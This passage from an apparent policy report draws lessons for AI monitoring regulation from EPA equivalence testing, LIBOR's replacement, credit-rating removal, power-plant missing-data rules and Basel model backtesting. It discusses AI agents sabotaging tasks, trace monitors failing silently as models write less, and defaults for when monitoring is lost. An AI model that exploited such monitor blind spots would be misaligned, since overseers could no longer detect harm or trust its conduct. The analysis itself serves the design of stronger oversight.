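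The process has become routine. The EPA designated three new equivalent methods in September 2025, according to its *Ambient Air Monitoring Reference and Equivalent Methods* (2025), and more in July 2026. A prescriptive rule can survive new technology this way because the law still names the filter but also sets out how another method can be used in its place.

### An approved instrument that read too high

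In July 2016 the EPA approved Teledyne's T640, a continuous monitor that estimates the mass of particles from the light they scatter. States liked it because it needed little maintenance and gave hourly results. They used about 30 in 2017 and about 400 in 2023.

EPA (2024) acknowledged that the T640 also read about 20% higher than filters next to it, and higher still in smoke from fires. Agencies reported the problem early on. The EPA's own audit programme, which takes portable filter samplers to selected sites each year, also found a consistent but smaller bias. The number of T640s kept growing despite the reports and audit results.

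In March 2022 the EPA's scientific advisers said the agency needed to deal with the bias. Teledyne then developed a correction from filter and T640 readings taken side by side across the country. The EPA approved it in April 2023, almost seven years after approving the instrument. In May 2024 the agency applied the correction to every uncorrected hourly reading back to 2017. It could do this because it had kept the original data, which it left available to the public.

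The correction is still in dispute. It depends on temperature, which EPA (2024) defended by saying that the T640's readings exceed the filters' by more when the air is colder than 20°C. Georgia's regulators replied that the EPA had not explained why. If anything, they expected the opposite, since particles can evaporate from a filter in warm weather and make it read too low. They had proposed a simpler correction, multiplying every reading by 0.82, according to Georgia EPD (2026). They found that Georgia's monitors still read 9.59% high on average after the official correction.

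That figure appears in the NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026), in which a group of manufacturers and mining companies asked the EPA to stop using T640 data in costly regulatory decisions. The coalition's members have a financial interest in lower readings, but their complaints about procedure are reasonable. The EPA at first kept the correction formula secret because Teledyne considered it confidential, and published it only after the public comment period had ended. The coalition also objects that the agency relied on Teledyne's analysis without releasing an independent one.

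The coalition's example of the harm to people is Klamath Falls, an Oregon town that was trying to bring its air within the limit. State officials noticed that their new monitors read 20–70% higher than other instruments beside them, but had to accept the results, so residents' efforts to cut pollution seemed to have failed. More places could soon be in this position, because a judge has ordered the EPA to decide by February 7 which areas break the new limit, using data up to 2025 (E&E News, *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*, 2026).

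The equivalence test did not detect the T640's error because a few weeks of measurements at several sites can't cover every mixture of dust, smoke and weather that 400 instruments will meet. But states still had filters, so they could show that the T640 was wrong and roughly by how much. In March 2024 the EPA also finalised a rule allowing filters to be used in routine operation to calibrate continuous monitors, which made equivalence something to keep checking after approval.

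### Methane leaks and the frequency of surveys

A continuous monitor and a filter are both used to measure the mass of particles in the air. But the instruments that find methane leaks at oil and gas sites measure different quantities from one another, so regulators couldn't compare their readings directly.

The oldest of these methods is a hand-held detector, which the EPA made a reference method in 1983 for leaks of smog-forming vapours. A technician moves a probe around each valve and joint and reads the concentration of gas there. Infrared cameras are much quicker, because they make a whole plume visible from several metres away. In 2008 the EPA allowed firms to use cameras instead, as long as they still surveyed with the hand-held detector once a year. By 2016 the camera was the standard method for new oil and gas sites, and the hand-held detector was the alternative.

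The EPA's methane rule of March 2024 went further and allowed aircraft, drones and other technologies. How often a firm must use one depends on its detection threshold, the smallest leak it can find 90% of the time. At sites that would otherwise need a camera survey every three months, a technology with a threshold of 1 kilogram an hour can replace those surveys if the firm uses it every three months. If the threshold is 15 kilograms an hour, the firm must use the technology every month and also do a full camera survey once a year.

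A large leak of 15 kilograms an hour and a small one of 1 kilogram an hour illustrate how the second option can be as good as the first. Both start just after a survey, and for simplicity each survey finds every leak at or above its threshold. The table shows how much methane escapes before anyone finds them.

| | Large leak | Small leak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive survey every three months | 32,400 kg | 2,160 kg | 34,560 kg |
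| Coarse survey every month, camera once a year | 10,800 kg | 8,760 kg | 19,560 kg |

The coarse technology does better here because it finds the large leak two months sooner. But with ten small leaks for each large one, 54,000 kilograms would escape under the sensitive survey and 98,400 under the coarse one. Whether the two options are equivalent therefore depends on the mix of leaks, which the EPA had to estimate with computer simulations. If its estimate is wrong, a firm can follow the schedule exactly and still release far more gas than the agency intended.

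The rule took effect in May 2024, but the EPA postponed several of its deadlines in 2025 and gave states until January 2027 to submit plans for existing sites. As a result, the scheme did not yet bind most older sites in 2026.

Methane monitoring also lost an instrument in June 2025, when the satellite MethaneSAT lost power and stopped responding. The Environmental Defense Fund had launched it in March 2024 to measure emissions from whole oil and gas regions. The loss was obvious immediately. The EPA's rule set a detection threshold and didn't name the satellite, so oil companies still had to survey for leaks. But researchers lost an independent way to check whether those surveys were reducing total emissions.

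An AI regulator could use the same trade-off between sensitivity and frequency. It might accept a weaker monitor if the developer ran it on every task, and demand a stronger one if the developer checked only a sample of tasks. This would work for faults that persist, such as an agent that keeps leaving small flaws in code, because the monitor would have many chances to catch them. It would do little about a single act of sabotage that is over in a minute.

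### Diesel cars that passed the smoke test

The smoke test in European vehicle inspections became unreliable without any visible sign that it had. An inspector presses the accelerator of a stationary diesel car while a device measures how much light the exhaust blocks. This worked on older diesels, which produced visible soot. Around 2010, particle filters that remove nearly all soot became standard on new diesel cars. The particles that escape through a cracked filter are often too small and too few to block much light, so a car could pass with its filter broken or even missing.

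The smoke meter could no longer detect the difference between a good filter and a bad one, even without cheating like Volkswagen's. It worked as well as it always had, but engines had become cleaner and the difference was now too small to measure. Inspection records would have shown a growing share of cars passing, which could be mistaken for success.

Particle counters solve this by counting the particles in each cubic centimetre of exhaust while the engine idles. Belgium introduced them in 2022, and the Netherlands and Germany in 2023, more than a decade after filters became common. The governments had to choose a new limit because nobody could convert the old one. The Dutch chose 1,000,000 particles per cubic centimetre and the Germans 250,000, so a car that emits 500,000 passes in the Netherlands but fails in Germany.

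Researchers could damage or remove a filter on purpose and then test the car, so they knew the right answer before either instrument gave a reading. This meant they could show that the smoke test no longer detected faulty filters.

Some AI models may now be like the cleaner diesels, since a trace monitor raises fewer flags when models write less down. A regulator could respond as the particle researchers did, by regularly testing the monitor on agents with a known fault.

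### What an equivalence test for AI monitors lacks

Rules that name a technique don't have to fail with it, but replacing the technique has been slow.

| Change | Who decided | On what evidence | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Method 9 to any credible evidence | The EPA, then each state | Data that bore on what the reference test would have found | 13 years after the Kaiser Steel ruling |
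| Correction of the T640 | The EPA, at the manufacturer's request | Readings taken beside filters | Almost 7 years after approval |
| From hand-held leak detectors to cameras | The EPA | Comparisons of how much leaked gas each would find | 25 years until cameras were allowed |
| From smoke tests to particle counters | National and regional governments | Cars with filters known to be faulty | More than 10 years after filters became common |

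If Mowshowitz is right, trace monitoring could fail within a year. An AI regulator would need to have the replacement procedure ready before the technique failed, as the EPA did for fine particles, because there wouldn't be time to write one afterwards.

Much of the EPA's procedure would carry over. A developer that wanted to replace a trace monitor with, for example, a probe of the model's activations could run both on the same tasks, covering several kinds of work and sabotage. The regulator could set acceptable miss and false alarm rates in advance, publish the method and have outsiders repeat the comparison. After approval, auditors could return every few months with new tasks, much as the EPA's auditors travel with portable samplers.

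Above all, AI lacks an agreed reference. The trace monitor is the obvious candidate, since a rule would probably name it, but it can't serve as the filter does because its own performance is falling. Suppose a trace monitor catches 900 out of 1,000 planted sabotage attempts this year and 600 next year. If a replacement only has to come within 20 of the trace monitor's score, a probe that catches 590 in both years would fail this year and pass next year, and the regulator would have approved the decline in detection.

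Planted sabotage attempts are a better reference because the testers know what the agent did. A fixed standard of 900 out of 1,000 would reject that probe in both years. The regulator would also need results for each kind of sabotage, because a monitor that missed every flaw hidden in a long program would have the same defect as the T640 in wildfire smoke.

Even so, planted sabotage is a weaker reference than a filter. A filter in Klamath Falls collects the particles that people there are breathing, while a planted attempt may not resemble what an agent would do for its own reasons. When two monitors disagree about a real task, investigators often have no equivalent of a filter sample to check and have to reconstruct what happened from logs and damaged files. Researchers would have to agree on a library of test attempts, keep revising it, and accept that it is a convention, as the filter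 partly is.

The comparison also has to happen while traces are still informative. Teledyne could work out a correction for the T640 because states were still running filters beside it, and the EPA could apply that correction to years of old records because it had kept the raw readings. Developers can do the equivalent now by running new monitors alongside trace monitors and keeping the original traces. If they wait until traces have disappeared, they can still test a new monitor on planted attempts, but they won't be able to compare its results on real work with those of the monitor it replaced.

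## Can the loss of a measure be planned for? Evidence from financial benchmarks and credit ratings

Running old and new monitors side by side helps only if it starts before the old one fails, and nobody knows when or how reasoning traces will fail. A rule drafted today would have to provide for the traces disappearing and for them becoming unreliable without anyone noticing.

Financial regulators have lost two widely used measures in recent years, LIBOR and credit ratings. They replaced LIBOR, an interest rate written into contracts worth more than $200 trillion, after years of preparation. The loss of credit ratings was much less orderly because Congress told regulators to stop relying on them without choosing a replacement.

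### A rate with hardly any loans behind it

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, measured what large banks would pay to borrow from wholesale lenders without collateral. Until the end of 2021, its administrator published 35 rates every London business day, covering five currencies and seven lengths of loan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The LIBOR Transition* (2022), each bank on a panel submitted its best estimate of what it would pay if it wanted to borrow. The administrator averaged the middle submissions so that no single bank could move the result very far.

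Other people's payments depended on this average. For example, a homeowner might pay interest at three-month LIBOR plus three percentage points. The US Congress's Joint Economic Committee counted more than 12 million American mortgages tied to LIBOR in one decade. Most of the $200 trillion was in derivatives, where the stated sum is used to calculate payments but is never itself paid.

Because banks submitted estimates, they could cheat. A trader whose contracts paid three months' interest on $10 billion would gain $250,000 if LIBOR rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. Barclays admitted misconduct in 2012 and agreed to pay a $160 million penalty, and Rabobank agreed to pay $325 million the next year, according to the Federal Reserve (Federal Register, 2023).

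Regulators dealt with the cheating fairly well. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the two bodies that replaced the FSA, began supervising LIBOR in April 2013. A new administrator set up an oversight committee, and every bank on the panel had to make a senior executive responsible for its submissions.

But after the 2008 financial crisis, banks had largely stopped borrowing in the way that LIBOR measured. *The future of LIBOR*, by the FCA's chief executive (Bailey, 2017), gives an extreme example. For one combination of currency and loan length, about a dozen banks submitted figures every business day, or some 3,000 submissions a year. In 2016, those banks made only 15 transactions that might have qualified as evidence. They based their other submissions on what they called "expert judgement".

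The failure was easy to miss because the number still appeared every day, and the people producing it were probably more careful and honest than ever. Bailey stressed that he did not suspect new wrongdoing, and asked how even the best-run benchmark could measure a market that barely existed. An AI developer could end up in the same position if it improved its procedures for reading traces, with better records and more staff, while the traces contained less and less information.

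### Contracts that assumed LIBOR would last

Many contracts had fallbacks, but their drafters had mostly been thinking of a short interruption, such as a day when the number failed to appear. If LIBOR ended for good, the common fallbacks would work badly or not at all:

- Some contracts told the parties to keep using the last published rate. A borrower with a variable rate and ten years left to pay would suddenly have a fixed one.
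- Some required a person to ask banks for quotes. Those banks had stopped making the loans in question, which was why LIBOR was in trouble in the first place.
- Some allowed a change only if other people agreed to it, such as the holders of a bond, and they could refuse.
- Some had no fallback. A speaker at a US Senate hearing, in a record published by govinfo, described older contracts whose authors had assumed that LIBOR would always exist.

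The first two fallbacks depended on LIBOR or on the market it measured, so the same event could disable both the measure and its replacement. An AI developer would repeat this mistake if it backed up a trace monitor with a second model that also read the traces.

Many fallbacks also took effect only if LIBOR was unavailable, so they would do nothing as long as somebody published a number under that name. The parties could not easily rewrite their contracts either. Most of the banks Bailey consulted thought it would be extremely difficult to reach every holder of an old contract, even in more than five years.

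### The duty to keep a written plan

The EU had already tried to make firms prepare for the loss of a benchmark. Article 28(2) of its Benchmarks Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), requires banks and other supervised firms that use a benchmark to "produce and maintain robust written plans" for what they would do if the benchmark changed materially or ended. Where feasible and appropriate, the plan must name an alternative and explain why it would be suitable. Firms must show the plan to their regulator on request and reflect it in their contracts.

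Firms can meet this duty without predicting when or why a benchmark will fail. ESMA's *Written plans under Article 28(2)* (2018), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, says that a robust plan sets out detailed actions for different scenarios, and that firms must continuously monitor the relevant factors and update the plan. A companion duty in Article 27, in the current text on EUR-Lex (2026), requires administrators to publish the circumstances in which a benchmark's measurement may become unreliable. The EU's AI Code similarly requires developers to state when their safety justification would fail.

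Written plans weren't enough for LIBOR. The duty to have them had applied since 2018, yet in February 2021 EU legislators found a "vast number" of contracts that would outlast LIBOR without adequate fallbacks. Their amendment, EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2021/168* (2021), suggests some reasons. Many users of LIBOR were not supervised firms, so they had no duty to plan, and some contracts could not be renegotiated in time. The amendment also called on regulators to monitor whether firms had plans, and suggested random checks.

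Britain later added a stricter check on administrators. Before changing its plan for ending a critical benchmark, an administrator must give the FCA an assessment of how widely people use the benchmark, what alternatives exist and how prepared its users are. The FCA normally has 60 days to consider whether the plan is good enough.

People also put off preparing for the loss of a measure when it has no end date. Bailey pointed to a Swiss reference rate that everyone had known for some time would not survive. Serious work on moving to its successor began only after the authorities agreed on an end date. So in July 2017 he set a date for LIBOR as well. The panel banks would support it until the end of 2021, after which the FCA would no longer persuade or compel them to take part.

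### Who could declare that LIBOR had failed

The industry and its regulators also corrected the conditions that trigger a fallback. In October 2020 the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body for derivatives, published a protocol that firms could sign to change the fallbacks in many of their contracts at once. Under the protocol, a replacement rate takes over if LIBOR ends, and also if the FCA finds that LIBOR no longer represents the market it is supposed to measure.

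The representativeness trigger addresses silent failure because it can take effect while the benchmark is still being published. It also gives the decision to someone who is not a party to the contract. If a lender and a borrower had to agree that LIBOR was no longer representative, whichever one was gaining from the published rate could deny it.

The FCA had this power because it supervised LIBOR's administrator. Under EU law, the regulator of a benchmark's administrator has the same role, and the regulator's public statement allows the European Commission to designate a replacement. If the EU has classed the benchmark as critical, the regulator must first use its other powers, such as making banks contribute data. It may declare failure only if the benchmark still doesn't reflect the market.

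The FCA made the declaration on March 5, 2021, announcing that 26 of the 35 rates would cease and the other nine would permanently stop being representative, on dates from the end of 2021 to June 2023 (FCA, 2021). It said it knew the statement would activate triggers in contracts. According to Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021), the statement also fixed the terms of the replacement rates, long before anyone had to use them. Firms therefore knew what they would pay and when the change would happen.

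This is weaker evidence than it looks that a regulator will act on a silent failure, though. The market had thinned drastically by 2016, but the declaration came almost five years later. It followed public notices from most of the panel banks that they were leaving. In the intervening years, the FCA had kept LIBOR going because it feared the disruption if so many contracts suddenly lost their rate. An AI regulator would have a similar reason to delay if its declaration could force a leading company to withdraw its best model. A rule that only permits the regulator to declare a monitor unreliable could therefore leave that monitor in place for years.

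### A new rate and a fixed spread

For dollars, the replacement was the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US Treasury securities as collateral. SOFR is calculated from actual transactions in a large market, so nobody has to estimate it.

SOFR also measures something different from LIBOR. A lender with collateral faces less risk than one without, and LIBOR covered loans of up to a year, so LIBOR was usually higher. If contracts had simply swapped one rate for the other, lenders would have lost money and borrowers would have gained for no good reason. The solution was to add a fixed spread, based on the median difference between the two rates over five years:

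replacement for three-month LIBOR = three-month Term SOFR + 0.26161%

Term SOFR is a forward-looking version of SOFR for loans of a set length. Suppose a company owes $1 million at three-month LIBOR plus 2%, and Term SOFR is 4%. Its new rate is 4% + 0.26161% + 2%, or 6.26161%, so the company pays about $15,654 for a quarter of a year. Without the 0.26161% spread, it would have paid $15,000, and the lender would have lost about $654 every quarter.

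The spread preserves the typical difference between the rates but not how that difference changed over time. If trouble at banks would have pushed LIBOR one percentage point above SOFR, the company in the example would have paid $17,500 under its old contract, but it still pays $15,654 under the new one. Bailey thought that many users had never needed a rate that rose with bank risk, since an ordinary company gains nothing from paying more interest when banks become riskier. A bank might miss having such a rate on its loans if its own funding costs rose in a crisis.

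The Federal Reserve's rule, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Regulation ZZ*, made the transition more gradual for American consumers. The spread on their loans started at the actual difference between LIBOR and its replacement on LIBOR's last day, then moved to the fixed figure over a year. If the difference that day had been 0.10%, a borrower's spread would have been about 0.18% after six months.

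### The LIBOR Act and synthetic LIBOR

The ISDA protocol covered only firms that signed it. For contracts that the parties could not amend, Congress passed the LIBOR Act in March 2022. The Act voided fallbacks that relied on old LIBOR values or on polling banks, effective the day after dollar LIBOR's panel ended. The Federal Reserve's SOFR-based rate automatically replaced LIBOR in contracts left with no usable fallback, and also applied where the person named in a contract to choose a new rate failed to do so.

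The Act also protected people from being sued for using the Federal Reserve's rate. It left alone any contract that already named a workable replacement, such as the prime rate (a common base for US bank loans), and it let parties opt out in writing. Congress therefore only had to make sure that every contract had a rate, without deciding what was best for each one.

Outside the United States, the FCA temporarily required the administrator to keep publishing a few of the most widely used rates under the old name but with a new formula. These rates were known as synthetic LIBOR. The dollar version was Term SOFR plus the same fixed spreads (Justia, 2023). The FCA called synthetic LIBOR a fair approximation of what LIBOR would have been, but also declared that it was not representative of the original market. UK firms could not use it in new contracts. The synthetic yen rates lasted only a year,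 and the last dollar ones ended in September 2024.

Some American contracts named the prime rate as a fallback but switched to it only if LIBOR was unavailable. Synthetic LIBOR kept a rate called LIBOR available, so these contracts did not switch. The Federal Reserve considered moving them to their fallbacks anyway but concluded that the Act gave it no power to do so. One commenter had asked the Federal Reserve to work with the FCA to avoid publishing synthetic LIBOR at all.

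An AI developer could create a similar stopgap by having a second model write a readable summary of the first model's latent reasoning. Software that expected a trace would keep running, and rules triggered by a missing trace would not take effect. But the summary might leave out what a monitor needed to see. A regulator that allowed such summaries would have to label them as a substitute, as the FCA did with synthetic LIBOR, and prevent developers from counting them as original traces.

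### Credit ratings and section 939A

Credit rating agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. US regulators began using these grades in their rules in the 1930s, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Capital is the owners' own money, which absorbs losses first. The SEC later used ratings to limit what money market funds could buy.

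Ratings were convenient because an inspector could check one in seconds. But the companies selling the bonds usually paid for the ratings, and once regulators required a good grade, those companies had to get one whether or not investors trusted it. In the years before the 2008 crisis, agencies gave AAA grades to huge numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Until the downgrades began, a bank holding these securities looked sound to an inspector who relied on the ratings.

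Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which gave every federal agency a year to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings. Agencies then had to remove the ratings and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness they thought appropriate. Congress wanted banks and regulators to do their own analysis. It did not name a replacement or provide a transitional arrangement, and the SEC was still removing ratings from its rules in 2023.

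Regulators replaced credit ratings in two main ways. The first was to rely on banks' own judgement. From 2013, a national bank could buy a bond if it determined that the risk of default was low and that it could expect full and timely repayment. The bank could still look at ratings, but it could no longer rely on them alone. The second was to calculate how much capital a bank needed against a mortgage security with a formula, using facts such as how many of the underlying loans were overdue and how much of any loss other investors would bear first.

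Some of the best evidence on what happens after such a change comes from insurers. Section 939A didn't cover them, because the states regulate American insurance, but state regulators had already made a similar change. At the end of 2009 they stopped using ratings to set capital requirements for securities backed by home mortgages. Instead, they hired PIMCO, an investment firm, to estimate the expected loss on each security, and compared the estimate with the security's value in the insurer's accounts.

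Suppose an insurer paid $100 for a security and has since written its value down to $60, and the average repayment predicted by the model is $62. The insurer has no further expected loss, so it needs only as much capital as it would for a very safe bond. But the security might repay $84 or only $40, and capital is supposed to cover the loss if it repays $40. Ratings have faults, but a rating would have classed the security as risky, and the insurer would have needed much more capital.

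The economists Bo Becker, Marcus Opp and Farzad Saidi found in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* that the new method had in effect removed the capital buffer against unexpected losses on these mortgage securities. Afterwards, insurers, especially those short of capital, were much more likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities than other downgraded bonds. Insurers also bought more of the riskier mortgage securities that came onto the market.

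Some of this may have been sensible, since the old rules could have forced insurers to sell at crisis prices. But the new measure left out part of the risk that ratings were at least meant to include, and the regulators did not adjust for the omission, as the fixed spread had adjusted for the difference between LIBOR and its replacement. An AI regulator that replaced one monitoring score with another would need a similar adjustment, or the new test might be much easier for developers to pass.

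### Less notice and no obvious successor

LIBOR is the most encouraging precedent for planning ahead, but its regulators worked under favorable conditions. They had chosen SOFR as the dollar replacement before Bailey gave his speech, and the market underlying SOFR was large and active. Reasoning traces have no comparable successor yet. LIBOR users also had more than four years' notice, and users of the main dollar rates had almost six, whereas trace monitoring could fail within a year if Mowshowitz is right.

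A more basic difference is what people used the measure for. Borrowers and lenders needed a number that both could accept, and an approximation that was fair on average served them nearly as well as the true figure, which is why a fixed spread and a synthetic rate could work. Overseers need to know whether a particular agent is sabotaging a particular task, and a substitute that is right on average may miss that sabotage.

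The FCA could also make one declaration for everybody, because all those contracts referred to the same published rates. An AI regulator would have to make its findings model by model, because traces might stop being informative in one company's new model while remaining useful in another's. It would also have to use data that mostly belongs to the developers. The FCA got evidence more easily. In 2017 it gathered market data from 49 banks to find out who was still lending and borrowing.

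The slowest part of ending LIBOR was changing contracts among millions of parties, many of whom had never heard of it. AI regulators would have an easier job in this respect, because only a few companies build the most advanced models and each can rewrite its own safety framework in weeks. Some of the preparation that took years in finance could therefore happen quickly if the regulator already had the power to declare that a monitor had failed.

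Planning can still be useful when a measure has no successor. Article 28(2) requires firms to name an alternative only where that is feasible, but they must always write down what they would do if they lost the benchmark. A developer with no second monitor could still decide in advance which agents it would take offline first, which it would restrict, and who in the company would give the order.

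## What should apply while monitoring is missing or unreliable?

A developer that loses its monitor can take its agents offline and lose revenue, or leave them running and expose the public to the risk of harm that nobody notices. If the rule sets no default for this situation, the public bears that risk, because the developer can keep the agents running until somebody proves that something is wrong.

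US regulators have detailed rules for when evidence from power plants or large banks is missing. They assume something unfavourable about the firm, and make the assumption harsher as the evidence gets worse.

### Power plants with missing hours

Large American power plants measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys every hour. Many are in trading programmes that require the owner to hand in one allowance for each ton emitted. Every hour therefore needs a figure, even when the monitor is broken. If owners could enter zero for those hours, a broken monitor would save them money. Part 75 of the EPA's regulations prevents this by specifying what to enter instead.

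The figure depends on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the plant's operating hours with quality-assured data, normally measured over the last 8,760 such hours (a year of continuous running). A monitor that is running but has failed its calibration check produces no quality-assured data, so the rule treats a detected fault the same as a missing record.

Suppose a plant runs day and night and normally emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour, at a concentration of 200 parts per million. Its monitor breaks for five days, during which the plant actually emits 120 tons. The readings just before and after the gap average 200. Over the previous 720 hours of valid readings, 90% were below 300, 95% were below 350, and the highest was 450. The plant's maximum potential concentration, which engineers can calculate from the sulphur in its fuel, is 1,500. The table applies the tiers in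 eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* to this plant.

| Monitor availability | Figure for a short gap | Figure for a longer gap | Reported for the five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after, for gaps of up to 24 hours | 90th percentile of the last 720 good hours, or the average if higher | 180 tons |
| 90% to under 95% | The same average, for gaps of up to 8 hours | 95th percentile, or the average if higher | 210 tons |
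| 80% to under 90% | Highest reading in the last 720 good hours | The same | 270 tons |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same | 900 tons |

A short failure brings almost no penalty for a plant with a reliable monitor, but a plant with a poor record may have to report several times its real emissions. A plant can also drop to a worse tier during the gap, because the owner must recalculate availability for every missing hour, according to FindLaw's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*. Five missing days reduce availability by up to 1.4 percentage points. A plant that started at 90.5% could drop below 90% after about 44 hours and report about 248 tons instead of 210.

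The cost depends on the price of an allowance. At $500, the plant in the top tier pays $30,000 for its 60 extra tons, and the plant in the bottom tier pays $390,000 for its 780. At $5, the plant in the bottom tier pays only $3,900, so its owner may delay calling a technician.

The eCFR lets owners avoid these figures by using readings from a certified backup monitor. Owners can also report less in the two lowest tiers if they show that the plant's scrubber was working properly during the gap.

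The figures in the upper tiers can still be too low. If the scrubber and the monitor failed together, the plant might emit five tons an hour while reporting one and a half. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) therefore requires owners to keep records that verify the scrubber's operation whenever data are missing. The default is safe only because these records provide separate evidence that the scrubber was working.

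### Banks whose models miss losses

A bank may use its own model to calculate how much capital it needs for its trading. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international banking standards, requires the bank to check the model against its actual trading results. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

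Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank counts exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year. It makes one count from its actual profits and losses and another from those it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions unchanged, then uses the higher count. A day also counts as an exception if the bank can't calculate the loss or the estimate.

The number of exceptions determines a multiplier, which the bank applies to the model's estimate of risk:

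- In the green zone, with up to four exceptions, the multiplier is 1.50.
- In the amber zone, it rises from 1.70 at five exceptions to 1.92 at nine.
- In the red zone, with ten or more, it is 2.00, and the supervisor may forbid the bank to use the model.

In a simplified example, a bank with a risk estimate of $2 billion would need $3 billion of capital in the green zone, $3.4 billion after five exceptions and $4 billion after ten.

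The Committee chose the increases mainly to correct the estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses stay within the estimate on 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, raising the estimate by about 13% corrects for this. The increase from 1.50 to 1.70 is also about 13%.

Even a sound model will have some exceptions, 2.5 a year on average. If days are independent, the chance that it has at least five and incurs a penalty is:

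1 − Σ C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 10.8%

The sum runs over k from 0 to 4, and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The same calculation shows how often worse models escape detection. These figures come from the tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Days on which losses exceed the estimate | Chance of green | Chance of amber | Chance of red |
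|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (sound model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that is wrong twice as often as it should be passes almost half the time. If the Committee penalised banks only at ten exceptions, it would almost never penalise a bank with a sound model, but it would miss a model that is wrong 3% of the time in 78% of years. The Committee therefore rejected a single threshold. A moderate number of exceptions is weak evidence of a bad model, so it leads to a moderate penalty.

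Real exceptions also cluster, because one shock can produce several bad days in a row. The trade publication Risk.net reported in *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone* that Barclays moved from green to amber in the second quarter of 2025 after four exceptions caused by tariff news. A sound model therefore probably has a higher chance of a penalty in a turbulent year than the table suggests.

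### When a trading desk loses its model

The Basel standard also tests each trading desk, a team that trades under one strategy. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must stop using its model and calculate capital with the standardised approach, a formula in which regulators set the risk weights. The same applies if it has more than 30 exceptions against a lower loss estimate, which losses should exceed on 2.5% of days.

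The limit of 12 is lenient. By the same calculation, a desk whose losses exceeded the main estimate on 5% of days, five times as often as they should, would stay within the limit in about half of all years.

Counting exceptions is also a poor way to detect a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss. A model might omit the chance that a foreign government defaults and have a perfect record until one does. The standard therefore adds a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the risk model's daily results with those from the systems the bank's traders use to value their positions. If the risk model omits something that affects prices, the two sets of results should differ. A desk fails if their correlation is below 0.70 or their distributions differ by too much. To use its model again, the desk must reach the test's green zone, which requires a correlation above 0.80, and have stayed within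 the exception limits for the past 12 months.

Risk.net's *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that penalties for two breaches in one quarter added $4.1 billion to the bank's market risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate its required capital. If the bank needed capital equal to 10% of that total, the breaches would require another $410 million.

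Losing the model altogether would cost much more. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* describes a study by trade groups and the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. They estimated that new American proposals would raise market risk-weighted assets by 89% under the standardised approach and by 30% if banks could use models for some desks. On those figures, banks without models would have market risk-weighted assets about 45% higher than banks with them. The trade groups were arguing for lower requirements, but the gap explains why a bank would spend money to keep approval for its models.

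### American and European rules in 2026

Neither the United States nor the EU had fully applied this version of the Basel standard by early December 2026. US regulators proposed a replacement for the 2013 American market risk rule in March, but the old rule, which also raises a multiplier as exceptions accumulate, was still in the federal code in August. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a law firm's memo, explains that under the proposal the standardised approach would become the default, and only desks with prior approval could use models. A desk that failed the count of exceptions would have to stop using its model as soon as regulators finished their quarterly review, but failing the attribution test would have no automatic consequences for the first three years.

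The Federal Reserve's top supervisor told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026) dates the vote December 10.

The EU postponed its version twice, until January 1, 2027, and then had no power to delay it again. In June the European Commission adopted a temporary measure that would give banks a multiplier to offset the increase in their capital requirements. According to the consultancy iason, the measure also relaxes the attribution test until the end of 2029. MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the member states' governments had three months to object, which could be extended by another three.

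Both sets of changes therefore relax the test that is best at finding flaws before they cause losses. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to keep penalties for visible failures and postpone those for hidden ones.

### Why firms pay to keep evidence

Neither default requires the regulator to prove that a plant polluted or that a bank took too much risk. The firm pays because it lacks good evidence, so it has a reason to buy a backup monitor or improve its model before anything fails. The Basel Committee intended this effect, and noted in its original explanation of the checks that many commenters wanted strong incentives for banks to keep improving their models.

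Suppose an AI company's agents earn $2 million a day with full permissions and $500,000 with restricted ones, and its monitor is broken or fails its tests on 20 days a year. If the restrictions apply automatically on those days, the company loses $30 million a year. A second monitor that covers 18 of the 20 days would recover $27 million of that. Without this default, the agents keep full permissions on all 20 days and the second monitor adds no revenue.

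A default rule encourages a developer to keep its monitor working only if the default is worse for the developer than the restrictions the monitor's results would lead to. Suppose a regulator bans an agent when its monitor misses more than 5% of sabotage attempts, but only requires a weekly report when there is no monitor. A developer that expects a miss rate of 10% could avoid the ban by switching the monitor off.

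The default also can't depend on the lost evidence. Engineers can work out a maximum potential concentration from the fuel without the chimney monitor, and a bank can use the standardised approach without its own model. An AI default should likewise work without anyone having to read the AI's reasoning.

### Restrictions for AI agents

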